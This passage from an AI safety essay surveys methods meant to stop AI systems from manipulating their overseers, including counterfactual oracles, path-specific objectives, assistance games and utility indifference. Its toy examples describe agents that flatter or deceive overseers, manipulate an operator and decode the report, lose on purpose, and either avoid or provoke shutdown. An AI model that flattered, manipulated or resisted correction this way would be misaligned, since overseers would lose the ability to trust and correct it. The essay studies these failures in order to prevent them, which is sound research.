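In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

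When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain of banking and asking the father makes the child certain of medicine, so the same world would have to correspond to both careers.

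An unriggable learning process can still give an agent a reason to change its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding its colour. Before the flip, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it gets its reward when the opponent wins. The expected reward function is the same either way, so reversing the goal doesn't count as rigging. The agent reverses it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

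Riggable learning is worse, because it can make the child choose an action that scores lower under both reward functions. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career. When the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this fault after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process has it.

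The overseer in the running example is riggable if the assistant treats whatever setting results from its message as its reward function. By this definition, the true report rigs the process just as flattery does, because both change the expected reward function.

Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a sealed envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence that function. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again can't influence the reward function. It can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

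An uninfluenceable process restricts how the agent arrives at its reward function, but not what that function rewards. The instruction to keep the overseer satisfied is uninfluenceable, and it rewards flattery here just as it does under current-RF optimization. The paper's main theorem shows the same limitation. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. This applies to the chess example too, so under some uninfluenceable process the player also reverses its goal and loses on purpose. The property is useful only if the designers have tied the reward function to the right facts about the world. They also have to do this in advance, since Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable.

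### Experiments with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts next to a pile of money and a stethoscope, with the father one step away and the mother two. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent learns its career from the first parent it visits, and until then it gives each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to walk to the mother, so its correct career is the one she would name. Both agents learned by Q-learning, and the researchers repeated each run 1,000 times. The table gives the reward each agent's best policy earns by the mother's standards.

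| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to walk over and ask her before the answer counts. In the second, it asks neither parent. It knows that either would say "doctor", but until it hears that answer, it can take the money and credit itself with half of the banker's reward. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer.

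These are real failures, and the counterfactual agent avoids them all. But the experiment assumes that the mother is right. If the safe policy had been to visit the father, the standard agent's behaviour in the third row would have been correct. The agents also start with accurate beliefs about what each parent might say, so the runs don't test whether an agent could estimate a counterfactual from data. Finally, the agent can choose which parent to ask but can't change either parent's mind, so the experiment leaves out the kind of influence an overseer has most reason to worry about.

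### Learning the overseer's values directly

Another way to make the reward function independent of the AI is to treat it as a hidden fact about the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, but the robot knows only how likely each candidate is. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be written into the objective. Researchers now often call these games assistance games.

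Such a robot can't tamper with its reward function, because the function is whatever the person really wants. It can only affect the evidence about what that is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that, under adapted versions of their three assumptions, the robot's only instrumental goal for the person's feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, a robot that trusts the user goes straight to the user's tile to find out what to collect. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of corrections, the robot would not learn from it.

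The weak point is how the robot interprets feedback. It needs to know how likely the person is to say or do each thing, given what they really want. It can't learn this from data, because nobody observes what the person really wants, so the designer has to specify it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests assuming that people choose roughly rationally and are more likely to pick better options. People who have been deceived do not fit that assumption. In the running example, suppose the overseer moves to setting 2 after a report. The designer would have to specify whether this move reveals the overseer's true values or shows that they were led astray. If it reveals their values, the assistant has an incentive to send the report. If they were led astray, the assistant ignores their new wishes. The safe policy required the same decision, which the designer now has to make when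 modeling the person.

The hidden reward function doesn't rule out manipulation either. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example where the agent manipulates the operator and then corrects for it. The operator wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, which are equally likely. If left alone, the operator reports the number accurately. If the agent manipulates the operator, the reported number goes up by one, with 2 becoming 0. An agent that knows about this shift can work out the true number. Manipulating and decoding earns slightly more than 2/3, while leaving the operator alone and obeying earns 2/3. The optimal agent therefore manipulates the operator and then does something other than what the operator asked for.

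This works as long as the agent is right about the effect of its manipulation. Carey and Everitt add a second possible operator, who responds differently to manipulation. If the agent prepares for the wrong operator, it decodes the report wrongly and gets −2/3, which is worse than being shut down. If it leaves the operator alone and obeys, it gets 2/3 with either operator. When a person's words reach the agent only through a code the agent devised, the person can no longer correct the agent if the code is wrong.

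Carey and Everitt also review earlier findings that agents of this kind meet all of Soares and colleagues' informal requirements for corrigibility in some toy problems, but may ignore instructions if the person is not fully rational or if the agents' initial beliefs about the person are inaccurate.

Recent work has made assistance games much easier to solve. Earlier studies considered at most about ten possible reward functions, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that exact planning is still too slow to do while the robot is running, and solves the game exactly for problems where one time step is enough to determine what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. In each round the human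 acts on private information and the assistant then responds, so the assistant can't influence the human's choice in that round. These papers make progress on inferring what a person wants when that is fixed, but the overseer in the running example has several settings, and the table doesn't mark any of them as the real one.

### Answers that nobody reads

For a system that only answers questions, designers can produce the counterfactual instead of estimating it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it.

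An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can phrase an answer so that people who read it make it come true. To prevent this, a separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The oracle earns reward only in those cases, based on how well the erased answer matches what then happened. It doesn't know which answers will be erased, so it does best by always giving the answer that would be accurate if unread. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a twin network. What happens in the world where people read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

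The baseline here is what happens when nobody reads the answer. Each erasure lets the designers observe that directly, so they don't need a model of how people react to answers. But some questions have to go unanswered, and somebody has to be able to check the answer against later events. The method suits forecasts, particularly warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can give such a warning without losing reward when people heed it. The same paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so real users always get their answers. The system then depends on that model to predict what would happen if nobody read them.

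Most requests to an assistant are not for forecasts. In the running example, the true report is valuable because the overseer reads it and changes course, but only cases where nobody would have read it count for reward.

### Staying close to the null policy

The methods so far use the counterfactual to grade the AI's work. AI safety researcher Max Harms has instead used it to measure manipulation, by comparing the values a person is likely to have under the AI's policy with those they would likely have under a null policy. Under the null policy, the AI does nothing. Harms's score for a policy multiplies the power it gives the person by the similarity of the two distributions of values, which ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Harms called this measure overly simple and used it for lack of a better one.

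One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under the null policy, the overseer in the running example is certain to stay at setting 1. Silence doesn't change this, so its distance is 0. The true report moves 0.8 of the probability to setting 2, and flattery moves 0.9 to the lax setting. By this measure, informing the overseer is nearly as manipulative as flattering them.

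Suppose the assistant maximizes observed reward minus a penalty of λ times the distance. Silence scores 5, the report scores 7.4 − 0.8λ, and flattery scores 9.5 − 0.9λ. Flattery scores highest when λ is below 5, and silence does when λ is above 5. The report never scores highest, because its observed reward exceeds that of silence by only 3 points per unit of distance, compared with 5 for flattery.

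Harms saw that the measure discourages the AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. Harms also accepted that it stops the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. If a swindler would have won the overseer over without the AI, a warning from the AI moves the overseer away from the baseline. In the extreme, the AI might manipulate the overseer itself to keep the overseer's values where they would have been without it.

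Over longer periods, the null policy becomes a strange baseline, because the owners of an AI that never did anything would presumably switch it off and build another. If the replacement then changed the owners' values, the real AI would be under pressure to produce the same change. The envelope has the same problem, since people who had not turned this agent on might have turned on a different one. Using the overseer's idealized reflection as the baseline would avoid this problem, but it would require a definition of "ideal".

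Harms suggests shortening the comparison to a single minute. In this version, the AI has a tiny chance each minute, say one in 10³⁰, of freezing until the minute ends, and the baseline is what the overseer values in a minute when it freezes. This differs little from what the overseer values now, and it lets the AI build defences against outside manipulation when the overseer asks for them. But an AI that shifts the overseer's values very slightly each minute passes every comparison, because each one starts from values that the AI has already shifted. Harms has since withdrawn the whole formula because of a separate error in how it measured power.

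## Rewarding only effects that do not run through the overseer

Current-RF optimization and counterfactual reward functions both protect the standards the overseer uses to grade the work, but an agent can have other reasons to manipulate the overseer. In the budget example, the TI-ignoring assistant flattered the overseer to get more money to work with, even though it expected no softer grading. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses this by giving the agent credit only for what its actions achieve by routes other than changing the overseer.

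### Delicate state

The method first divides the world into two parts. The delicate state is both subtle and manipulable, such as a person's political beliefs. Everything else is robust state, and the agent may pursue its goals through that as usual.

A state is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. A reward may be impossible to enforce because the delicate state is the machinery that computes it. The law may forbid rewarding the state, as when a trading system could gain by moving a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences. In all these cases, leaving the delicate state out of the reward function fails because the agent can still use that state to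 change things the reward function depends on.

A state is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Farquhar and colleagues treat influence as deliberate when the agent has an incentive for it, so removing the incentive removes deliberate influence. Accidental influence remains, so the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit systems of this kind, where accidents are already unlikely and the danger comes from deliberate action.

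Whether people's beliefs are stable in this sense is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be stable, since most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many different directions. Nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable, though a single counterexample can show that it is not.

### Building the objective

To score a possible action, the designers do the following:

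1. Choose a default action, such as sending no message, and a policy for the agent's later actions.
2. Predict how the delicate state would develop after the default action.
3. Predict what the real action would do to everything else, with the predicted delicate state inserted at every step in place of the one the real action would produce.
4. Add up the ordinary rewards along this spliced history.

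Write a for the action, ā for the default, Z(ā) for the delicate state that would follow the default, and U for total reward. The path-specific objective is

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ] − E[ U(ā, Z(ā)) ].

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent only needs to maximize the first. The first term is the same kind of hybrid that served as a test for an instrumental control incentive, but here it is the objective. A standard agent instead maximizes E[ U(a, Z(a)) ].

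In the causal influence diagram, this means deleting every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state are deleted because the agent could otherwise influence the overseer indirectly, for instance by leaving a brochure on the desk. With these arrows gone, no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still takes people's beliefs into account when it plans.

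In the running example, suppose the default is silence and the delicate state is the overseer's setting. The assistant then plans as if the overseer will stay at setting 1 whatever message it sends. It expects to do project 1, so all three messages score 5, as they did for the TI-ignoring assistant. The two assistants differ over the budget. The TI-ignoring assistant held the overseer's standards fixed only where they determine the reward, so it still expected the extra money. The path-specific assistant uses setting 1 everywhere, so it expects the overseer to keep watching the budget, project 1 to still be worth 5, and flattery to gain nothing.

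It also has no reason to keep the overseer as they are. In the earlier example, the overseer had an even chance of finding the report elsewhere, which led the TI-considering assistant to send a soothing message. If the prediction under silence includes that chance, every message scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, including the soothing one. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, contrast this with a penalty on impact. An agent under such a penalty tries to avoid influencing people, which can mean stopping them from developing new interests, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to change people or to keep them the same.

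### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

Step 2 needs a prediction about the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one.

| Method | What replaces the real delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The state that would follow from a trusted default policy | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | The state that a rule predicts from the present one | The designers know how the state tends to change |
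| Fixed state | The present or initial state | The designers can record it and expect little change |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as rules of thumb. In the last example, a policy baseline of silence gives 6.5 for every message, and so does a state baseline with a rule that half of all overseers change their minds. A fixed state gives 5, because it ignores the chance that the overseer learns about project 2 elsewhere. All three remove the incentive as long as the inserted state doesn't depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the inserted state is the one the agent's actions would really produce, the result is the standard objective again.

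Several other proposals are versions of this one. Current-RF optimization inserts a fixed state, with the reward function as the delicate part. The frozen model of a user's preferences that Everitt and colleagues suggest in *Agent Incentives* also inserts a fixed state. Counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval both use a policy baseline. Decoupled approval rates an action other than the one taken, and its default policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time. Taylor had already proposed in 2016 that an agent could maximize a quantity while ignoring its effects through some channel. That proposal mostly concerned single decisions, and Farquhar and colleagues extend it to many steps in which the delicate and robust parts keep affecting each other.

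An agent with a counterfactual reward function may still question the overseer to find out how it will be graded. The path-specific objective, though similar, also removes this reason to ask, because it deletes every path into the overseer's state.

### What experiments cannot measure

The objective refers to a history that never happens, in which the agent acts one way and the overseer develops as if it had acted another way. For a single step, experiments can supply the pieces in principle. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the logic for treatments and outcomes. One experiment gives people the default and records how the intermediate variable responds. A second sets both the treatment and the intermediate variable by hand and records the outcome. Combining the two requires an assumption, which no experiment can check, that a person's response in the first is independent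 of their response in the second. (It also requires setting the intermediate variable by hand, which is awkward when that variable is somebody's opinion.)

This recipe fails over several steps. The problem is any variable that the action affects and that then affects the reward both directly and through the delicate state. The calculation needs two incompatible values of that variable for the same person, one that follows from the real action and one that follows from the default. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness.

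Suppose the overseer may respond to a message by giving the assistant access to project 2's files, which adds 2 points to project 2. An overseer who gives access also reads the files and moves to setting 2, while one who doesn't stays at setting 1. In a large trial, half of overseers give access after the true report, and the same share do after silence. To score the report, the assistant needs to know whether file access would follow the report and which setting would follow silence.

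If the same people open the files either way, half of them are at setting 2 with access, which scores 8 + 2 = 10, and the rest are at setting 1 without it, which scores 5, so the report averages 7.5. If the two halves are different people, those who open the files only after the report count as being at setting 1 with access, where project 1 is still best and scores 5. Those who would open them only after silence count as being at setting 2 without access, which scores 8, so the report averages 6.5. Silence averages 7.5 in both populations, so the report matches it in the first and scores one point lower in the second. As before, a trial that sends each overseer only one message can't distinguish the two populations.

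More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats these effects as impossible to estimate in general without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) explains that one option is to assume that a person's responses in different hypothetical worlds are independent. In the example, this assumption gives a score of 7, which is wrong for both populations. Farquhar and colleagues mention that milder assumptions can sometimes give bounds.

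A simulator avoids the problem because it can run the same person twice. The designers fix every random draw, run the simulated overseer once after the report and once after silence, and splice the two histories together. The result is exact for the simulated overseer, but for a real one it is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how individuals respond, which has to come from a source other than the trial.

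Sometimes an experimenter can do the splicing physically. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses counterfactual randomization, which sends a changed value to some of the mechanisms that depend on a variable and the original value to the others. A developer might show a rater an answer with the flattery edited out while running an automatic test on the original answer. This works only if someone can intervene at the point where the routes separate. Nobody can, for example, make an overseer's bookkeeping depend on one set of opened files and the overseer's opinions depend on another.

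A bad estimate doesn't restore the incentive, because the model contains no path through the inserted state as long as that state is unrelated to the agent's choice. But the agent then plans for an overseer who differs from the real one, so it may do its work badly.

### Pushing a person into the river

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a world small enough to solve exactly. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself. The method treats the person's position as the delicate state.

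A standard agent barges and then takes the short path. The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so it plans as if the person will stay where they are. In its plans, barging leaves the short path blocked, so it takes the long way.

They also ran an ε-greedy version, in which the agent takes a random action one time in ten. It sometimes pushes the person in by accident, and then the fixed state changes to the person's new position and the agent takes the short path. The last column of the table subtracts 11 for each barge. This penalty reflects what the designers want, but the agents never receive it.

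| Agent | What it does | Average reward | With the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, ε-greedy | Usually takes the long path, and the short one after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The low reward in the second row is intended, since the reward function left out something that mattered. The designers could have added the penalty in a case this simple, but the method is meant for cases where they can't say what the penalty should be.

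Taking the short path after an accident seems sensible here, because the person is in the river either way and an agent that refused would do worse on the corrected score. The same flexibility is less attractive with an overseer. If a careless message makes the overseer lax, the assistant plans around the lax setting from then on, just as a current-RF assistant does.

### The recommender simulation

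The second test used a simulation of news recommendation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for an algorithm changing its own inputs, as when a recommender changes its users. Each type of user has a level of interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty to the service. Users who get articles they like come back more often. By assumption, they also grow more interested in whatever the system shows them.

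In a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, small neural networks learn to predict what users will click. Ordinary training corrects each prediction separately, so it does not reward a network for making users easier to predict later. The simulation adds population-based training, which runs many networks in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A network whose earlier recommendations made its users more predictable then scores well and gets copied. The researchers say the incentive was present all along and the copying reveals it. Adding the copying raised accuracy and made users' interests change faster and further, although only networks above 60% accuracy showed the extra drift.

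Their remedy was context-swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes its users in a way that makes later reward easier to earn, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. They tested this on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should defect. Population-based training, which replaces weaker learners with copies of stronger ones, often produced cooperators anyway. Context-swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without copying, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where cooperation still reached 20%.

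Context-swapping did not work well in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a crude policy baseline with two faults. Each learner returns to the same environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it. The copies also become less alike over time, so the users a learner meets next are no longer a good guide to how its present users would have developed.

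Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to reshape people's tastes. They applied the path-specific objective at the copying stage, where they scored each network on one of three substitutes for its users' actual interests: the interests users had at the beginning, the interests they would have developed under random recommendations, or the interests given by a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at each step.

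All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline (random recommendations) slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context-swapping seemed to work well at first because the constant moves slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

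None of the methods stopped users' interests from drifting. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, since it kept showing users the topics they already liked. This drift doesn't require the network to have any incentive to change its users. In the paper's terms, users' interests in this simulation are not stable, so removing the incentive isn't enough to protect them.

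### Influence without an incentive

How far this carries over to real people depends on how they react. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who opposes a bill and whose feed keeps showing articles in favour of it. Their opinion can shift toward the bill in the long run if they keep reading as before, but it drifts back to where it began if they gradually use the service less. So with the same recommender, one user's state may be stable and another's unstable.

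Ward and colleagues accept that path-specific objectives do not address feedback loops such as echo chambers, and suggest combining them with other methods. One such method would be to cap the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over time, however the shift comes about. In the running example, a cap of 0.85 on total variation distance would allow the true report, which moves 0.8 of the probability, and forbid flattery, which moves 0.9. The cap separates the two only by luck, because honesty does not make a report move less probability, and a more convincing true report would exceed the cap.

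Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, raise the more damaging objection that the agent may learn to act just as if it were manipulating the delicate state, even after the incentive is formally removed. Their example is a mobile game that picks opponents for new players in order to sell weapons. Two of the weapons, a longsword and a flashy, expensive mace, are equally good. A new player who loses to an opponent with a mace comes to overrate the mace, and also learns how to use one. The designers tell the system to predict purchases as if matches changed the player's skills, as they really do, but not the player's ranking of the weapons.

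The system's data include no player who learned the mace without also overrating it, so they fit two explanations equally well. If the system attributes purchases to rankings, holding the ranking fixed removes the predicted gain from the mace, as intended. If it attributes purchases to skills, it still predicts a mace sale and picks the same opponent as before, because skill has become a proxy for the ranking. With enough varied data the system could separate the two explanations, but it would then rely on very unusual players, such as an artist who never thinks about which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks.

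Researchers who developed the incentive definition agreed that side effects remain possible, especially when the variable is correlated with the reward. Armstrong answered that the phrase "side effect" understates the danger, since the resulting behaviour can look exactly like deliberate manipulation. He seems right, because the graphical proof holds for the model in which the agent plans, and that model has to separate the overseer's delicate opinions from everything that changes along with them.

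The method works as intended when the predictions are good. Another reply to the post gives the example of a recommender that suggests five posts in a row, stopping if the user leaves. The user follows a link to a cat post 50% of the time and a link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but after one panda post they click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, while five cat posts bring about 0.97, so a recommender that maximizes clicks shows pandas. A recommender that ignores the change in the user's opinion predicts only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

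To predict those clicks, the recommender needs to know what users would do if earlier posts had not changed them. Carey and colleagues suggested learning this by showing each user only one post. The same reply points out that this would discard most of the data a recommender normally learns from.

### What happens to honest persuasion

The true report helps only by changing the overseer's mind, so a path-specific assistant, like the TI-ignoring one, has no incentive to send it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) demonstrates the strength and the weakness of this approach in two small games.

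In the first game, one player is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. The opponent sees the choice but not the strength, and wants to attack only weak players. The first player gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent attacks players who retreat, so a weak player does best to bluff, because defending earns it 2 points and retreating earns it 1. When the researchers removed the path through the opponent's decision during training, the player's choice could earn it only the 1 point for matching its type, and the weak player retreated honestly.

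In the second game, the agent knows a number and the other player has to guess it. The agent usually gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one. Here its whole reward depends on influencing the other player, so when that influence was not rewarded, the agent learned nothing and its reports were worthless.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which lets the agent adopt a new policy only if the policy passes a safety test. Their test used a formal definition of deception, under which an agent deceives another player if it intentionally causes that player's decision while the player holds a false belief that the agent doesn't share. The shielded agent was honest in both games and earned the highest reward an honest agent could get. But the test checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games, and the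 method had to start from a policy known to be safe.

Designers can recover some of the report's value by defining the delicate state more narrowly. Suppose flattery works by changing the overseer's mood, and the report works by changing the overseer's beliefs about the projects. If only mood is delicate, the assistant plans for an overseer in an ordinary mood whose beliefs may still change. The report then scores its full 7.4 and flattery scores 5, so the assistant sends the report. But a clever lie about project 2 also works through beliefs, so it would score 7.4 too. The graph can separate mood from belief, but it can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

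### Applications to language models

To apply the method to a deployed assistant, designers would need a causal graph of its user, a way to observe that user's beliefs, and a prediction of how those beliefs would develop. Farquhar and colleagues list the first two among the unsolved problems. Recent work with language models uses parts of the method.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent builds a causal influence diagram of its task, consults it when choosing actions, and revises it as it learns more. This makes the agent's reasoning easier for outsiders to check and might save designers some work drawing graphs by hand. But it doesn't change what the agent was trained to maximize, and an agent that could gain by manipulating its overseer would be a poor choice to decide which arrows the diagram includes.

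*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) describes a more closely related method, which protects the model from the user. Yang and Yeung observe that language models tend to agree with a confident user even when their internal belief hasn't changed. They divide influences on a model's answer into forbidden ones, such as pressure, phrasing and prestige, and permitted ones, meaning genuine evidence. Their method adjusts the model's internal activations without retraining, using the answer it would have given in a neutral context as a reference. The adjustments for an answer's content and for its caveats interfered little with each other, but control over stated confidence was weaker.

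This is the same substitution along a forbidden path, and here the counterfactual is easy to obtain, because a developer can ask the model the same question again without the pressure and record its answer. Using the method to protect an overseer would require knowing what the overseer would have thought without the message, and a person can't read a message, forget it and then report that.

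## Keeping the AI ignorant of, or indifferent to, its influence

An assistant with a path-specific objective may know that flattery works, but it gains nothing by using that knowledge. Other designs give the agent a false model in which it has no influence, add compensating rewards so that the overseer's decision doesn't affect its score, or keep it from learning how people work. In each case the agent may behave as if it couldn't influence the overseer, but the guarantees differ a lot.

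### A false model of the agent's own influence

Suppose the designers in the running example delete the arrow from the message to the overseer's setting in the assistant's planning model. All three messages then score 5, as they did under the path-specific objective, but this time because the assistant believes its message has no influence on the setting. TI-ignoring agents already plan with a milder false assumption, that their later actions will serve the present reward function.

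The guarantee lasts only as long as the assistant believes the model. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that its messages have no effect and that one overseer in ten is lax anyway. It gives the remaining 1% to the truth, that flattery makes nine overseers in ten lax. If it flatters three overseers and all three become lax, the truth becomes about seven times as probable as its original belief.

Designers can prevent this by having the assistant assign zero probability to the hypothesis that its messages influence overseers, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The assistant must then find another explanation for why flattery is followed by higher reward, perhaps that it happens to write flattery on days when overseers feel generous. This false belief is harmless if the assistant chooses messages by predicting what they would cause. If it chooses them by how much reward has followed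 each kind of message, it will still flatter.

Another option is to train the assistant in a simulation where the overseer's decisions don't depend on what the assistant does. But a capable learner has other data in which people respond to what they hear. A language model that has read about advertising and negotiation would have to believe that its own words are an exception, and its first real conversations would contradict that belief.

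Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, get the same behaviour without planting a false belief. Let Z be an event whose probability the agent can't change. An agent that maximizes R and treats Z as impossible behaves exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs that maximizes

R′ = c if Z happens, and R otherwise,

where c is any constant. Nothing the second agent does affects its reward when Z happens, so it plans only for the other cases. In their example, a robot at a concert venue gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and a human checks one attendee in a hundred at random. If the robot earns reward only for attendees whom the human checks, it acts as if the human checked everybody. It knows the truth, so there is nothing for it to find out. The counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, relies on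 the same principle. But Z has to be beyond the agent's control, as a random audit is and an overseer's opinion isn't.

### Compensation for being stopped

Compensation also leaves the agent's beliefs accurate. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that minds being destroyed would take control of the explosives or the person before defecting. An indifferent AI would skip this step because it only makes the plan harder, so the person could still stop the AI.

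The formula changes the AI's utility function u only in worlds where the event in question happens. For a stop command, the new utility of such a world is

v = u − U(stopped) + U(continuing).

U(stopped) and U(continuing) are the average utilities of worlds that share the same history up to the overseer's decision, with and without the stop. The average of v is the same in both branches, so the AI gains nothing by changing the probability of a stop. Designers can make this correction without understanding what u rewards. However, Armstrong's proof assumes that the event's probability is independent of everything before it, as in a coin toss, and he recommends using a quantum measurement. An overseer's decision doesn't meet this assumption because it depends on what the overseer has seen.

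A fixed utility bonus for shutting down is harder to get right. Soares and colleagues prove that if the bonus is too low, the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, the agent will sacrifice some to bring one about. In the second case, it might even do deliberate harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

Suppose the overseer in the running example stays at setting 1 but may stop the assistant before it does project 1. If the assistant stays silent, the overseer stops it with probability 0.4. Flattery lowers this probability to 0.1, and an alarming message raises it to 0.9. Writing either message takes time and reduces the value of the project from 5 to 4.5.

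| Message | Chance of a stop | Shutdown pays 0 | Shutdown pays 8 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.4 | 3 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 0.1 | 4.05 | 4.85 | 4.5 |
| Alarm | 0.9 | 0.45 | 7.65 | 4.5 |

The assistant flatters its overseer to avoid shutdown if shutdown gives it no reward, and frightens the overseer into shutting it down if the reward is 8. With compensation, it gets the value of continuing whether or not it is shut down, so it stays silent and saves the time manipulation would take.

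Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to an agent that changes goals partway through, using the wristband robot. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks for ID, and another if a human check exposes a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband. Half the attendees are old enough, and judging by looks is right two times in three. A robot that maximizes the total gives everyone a wristband and averages 0.99 points per attendee, whereas going by looks averages about 0.50. To prevent this, they adjust the robot's score once, when it moves to the bar, by adding its best possible score under the old goal minus its expected score under the new one. For an attendee with a wristband whom nobody checked, the adjustment is −1, which cancels the gain from the drink. The robot then goes by looks at the door and still serves drinks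 afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this isn't stable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting the adjustment.

### What a compensated agent neglects

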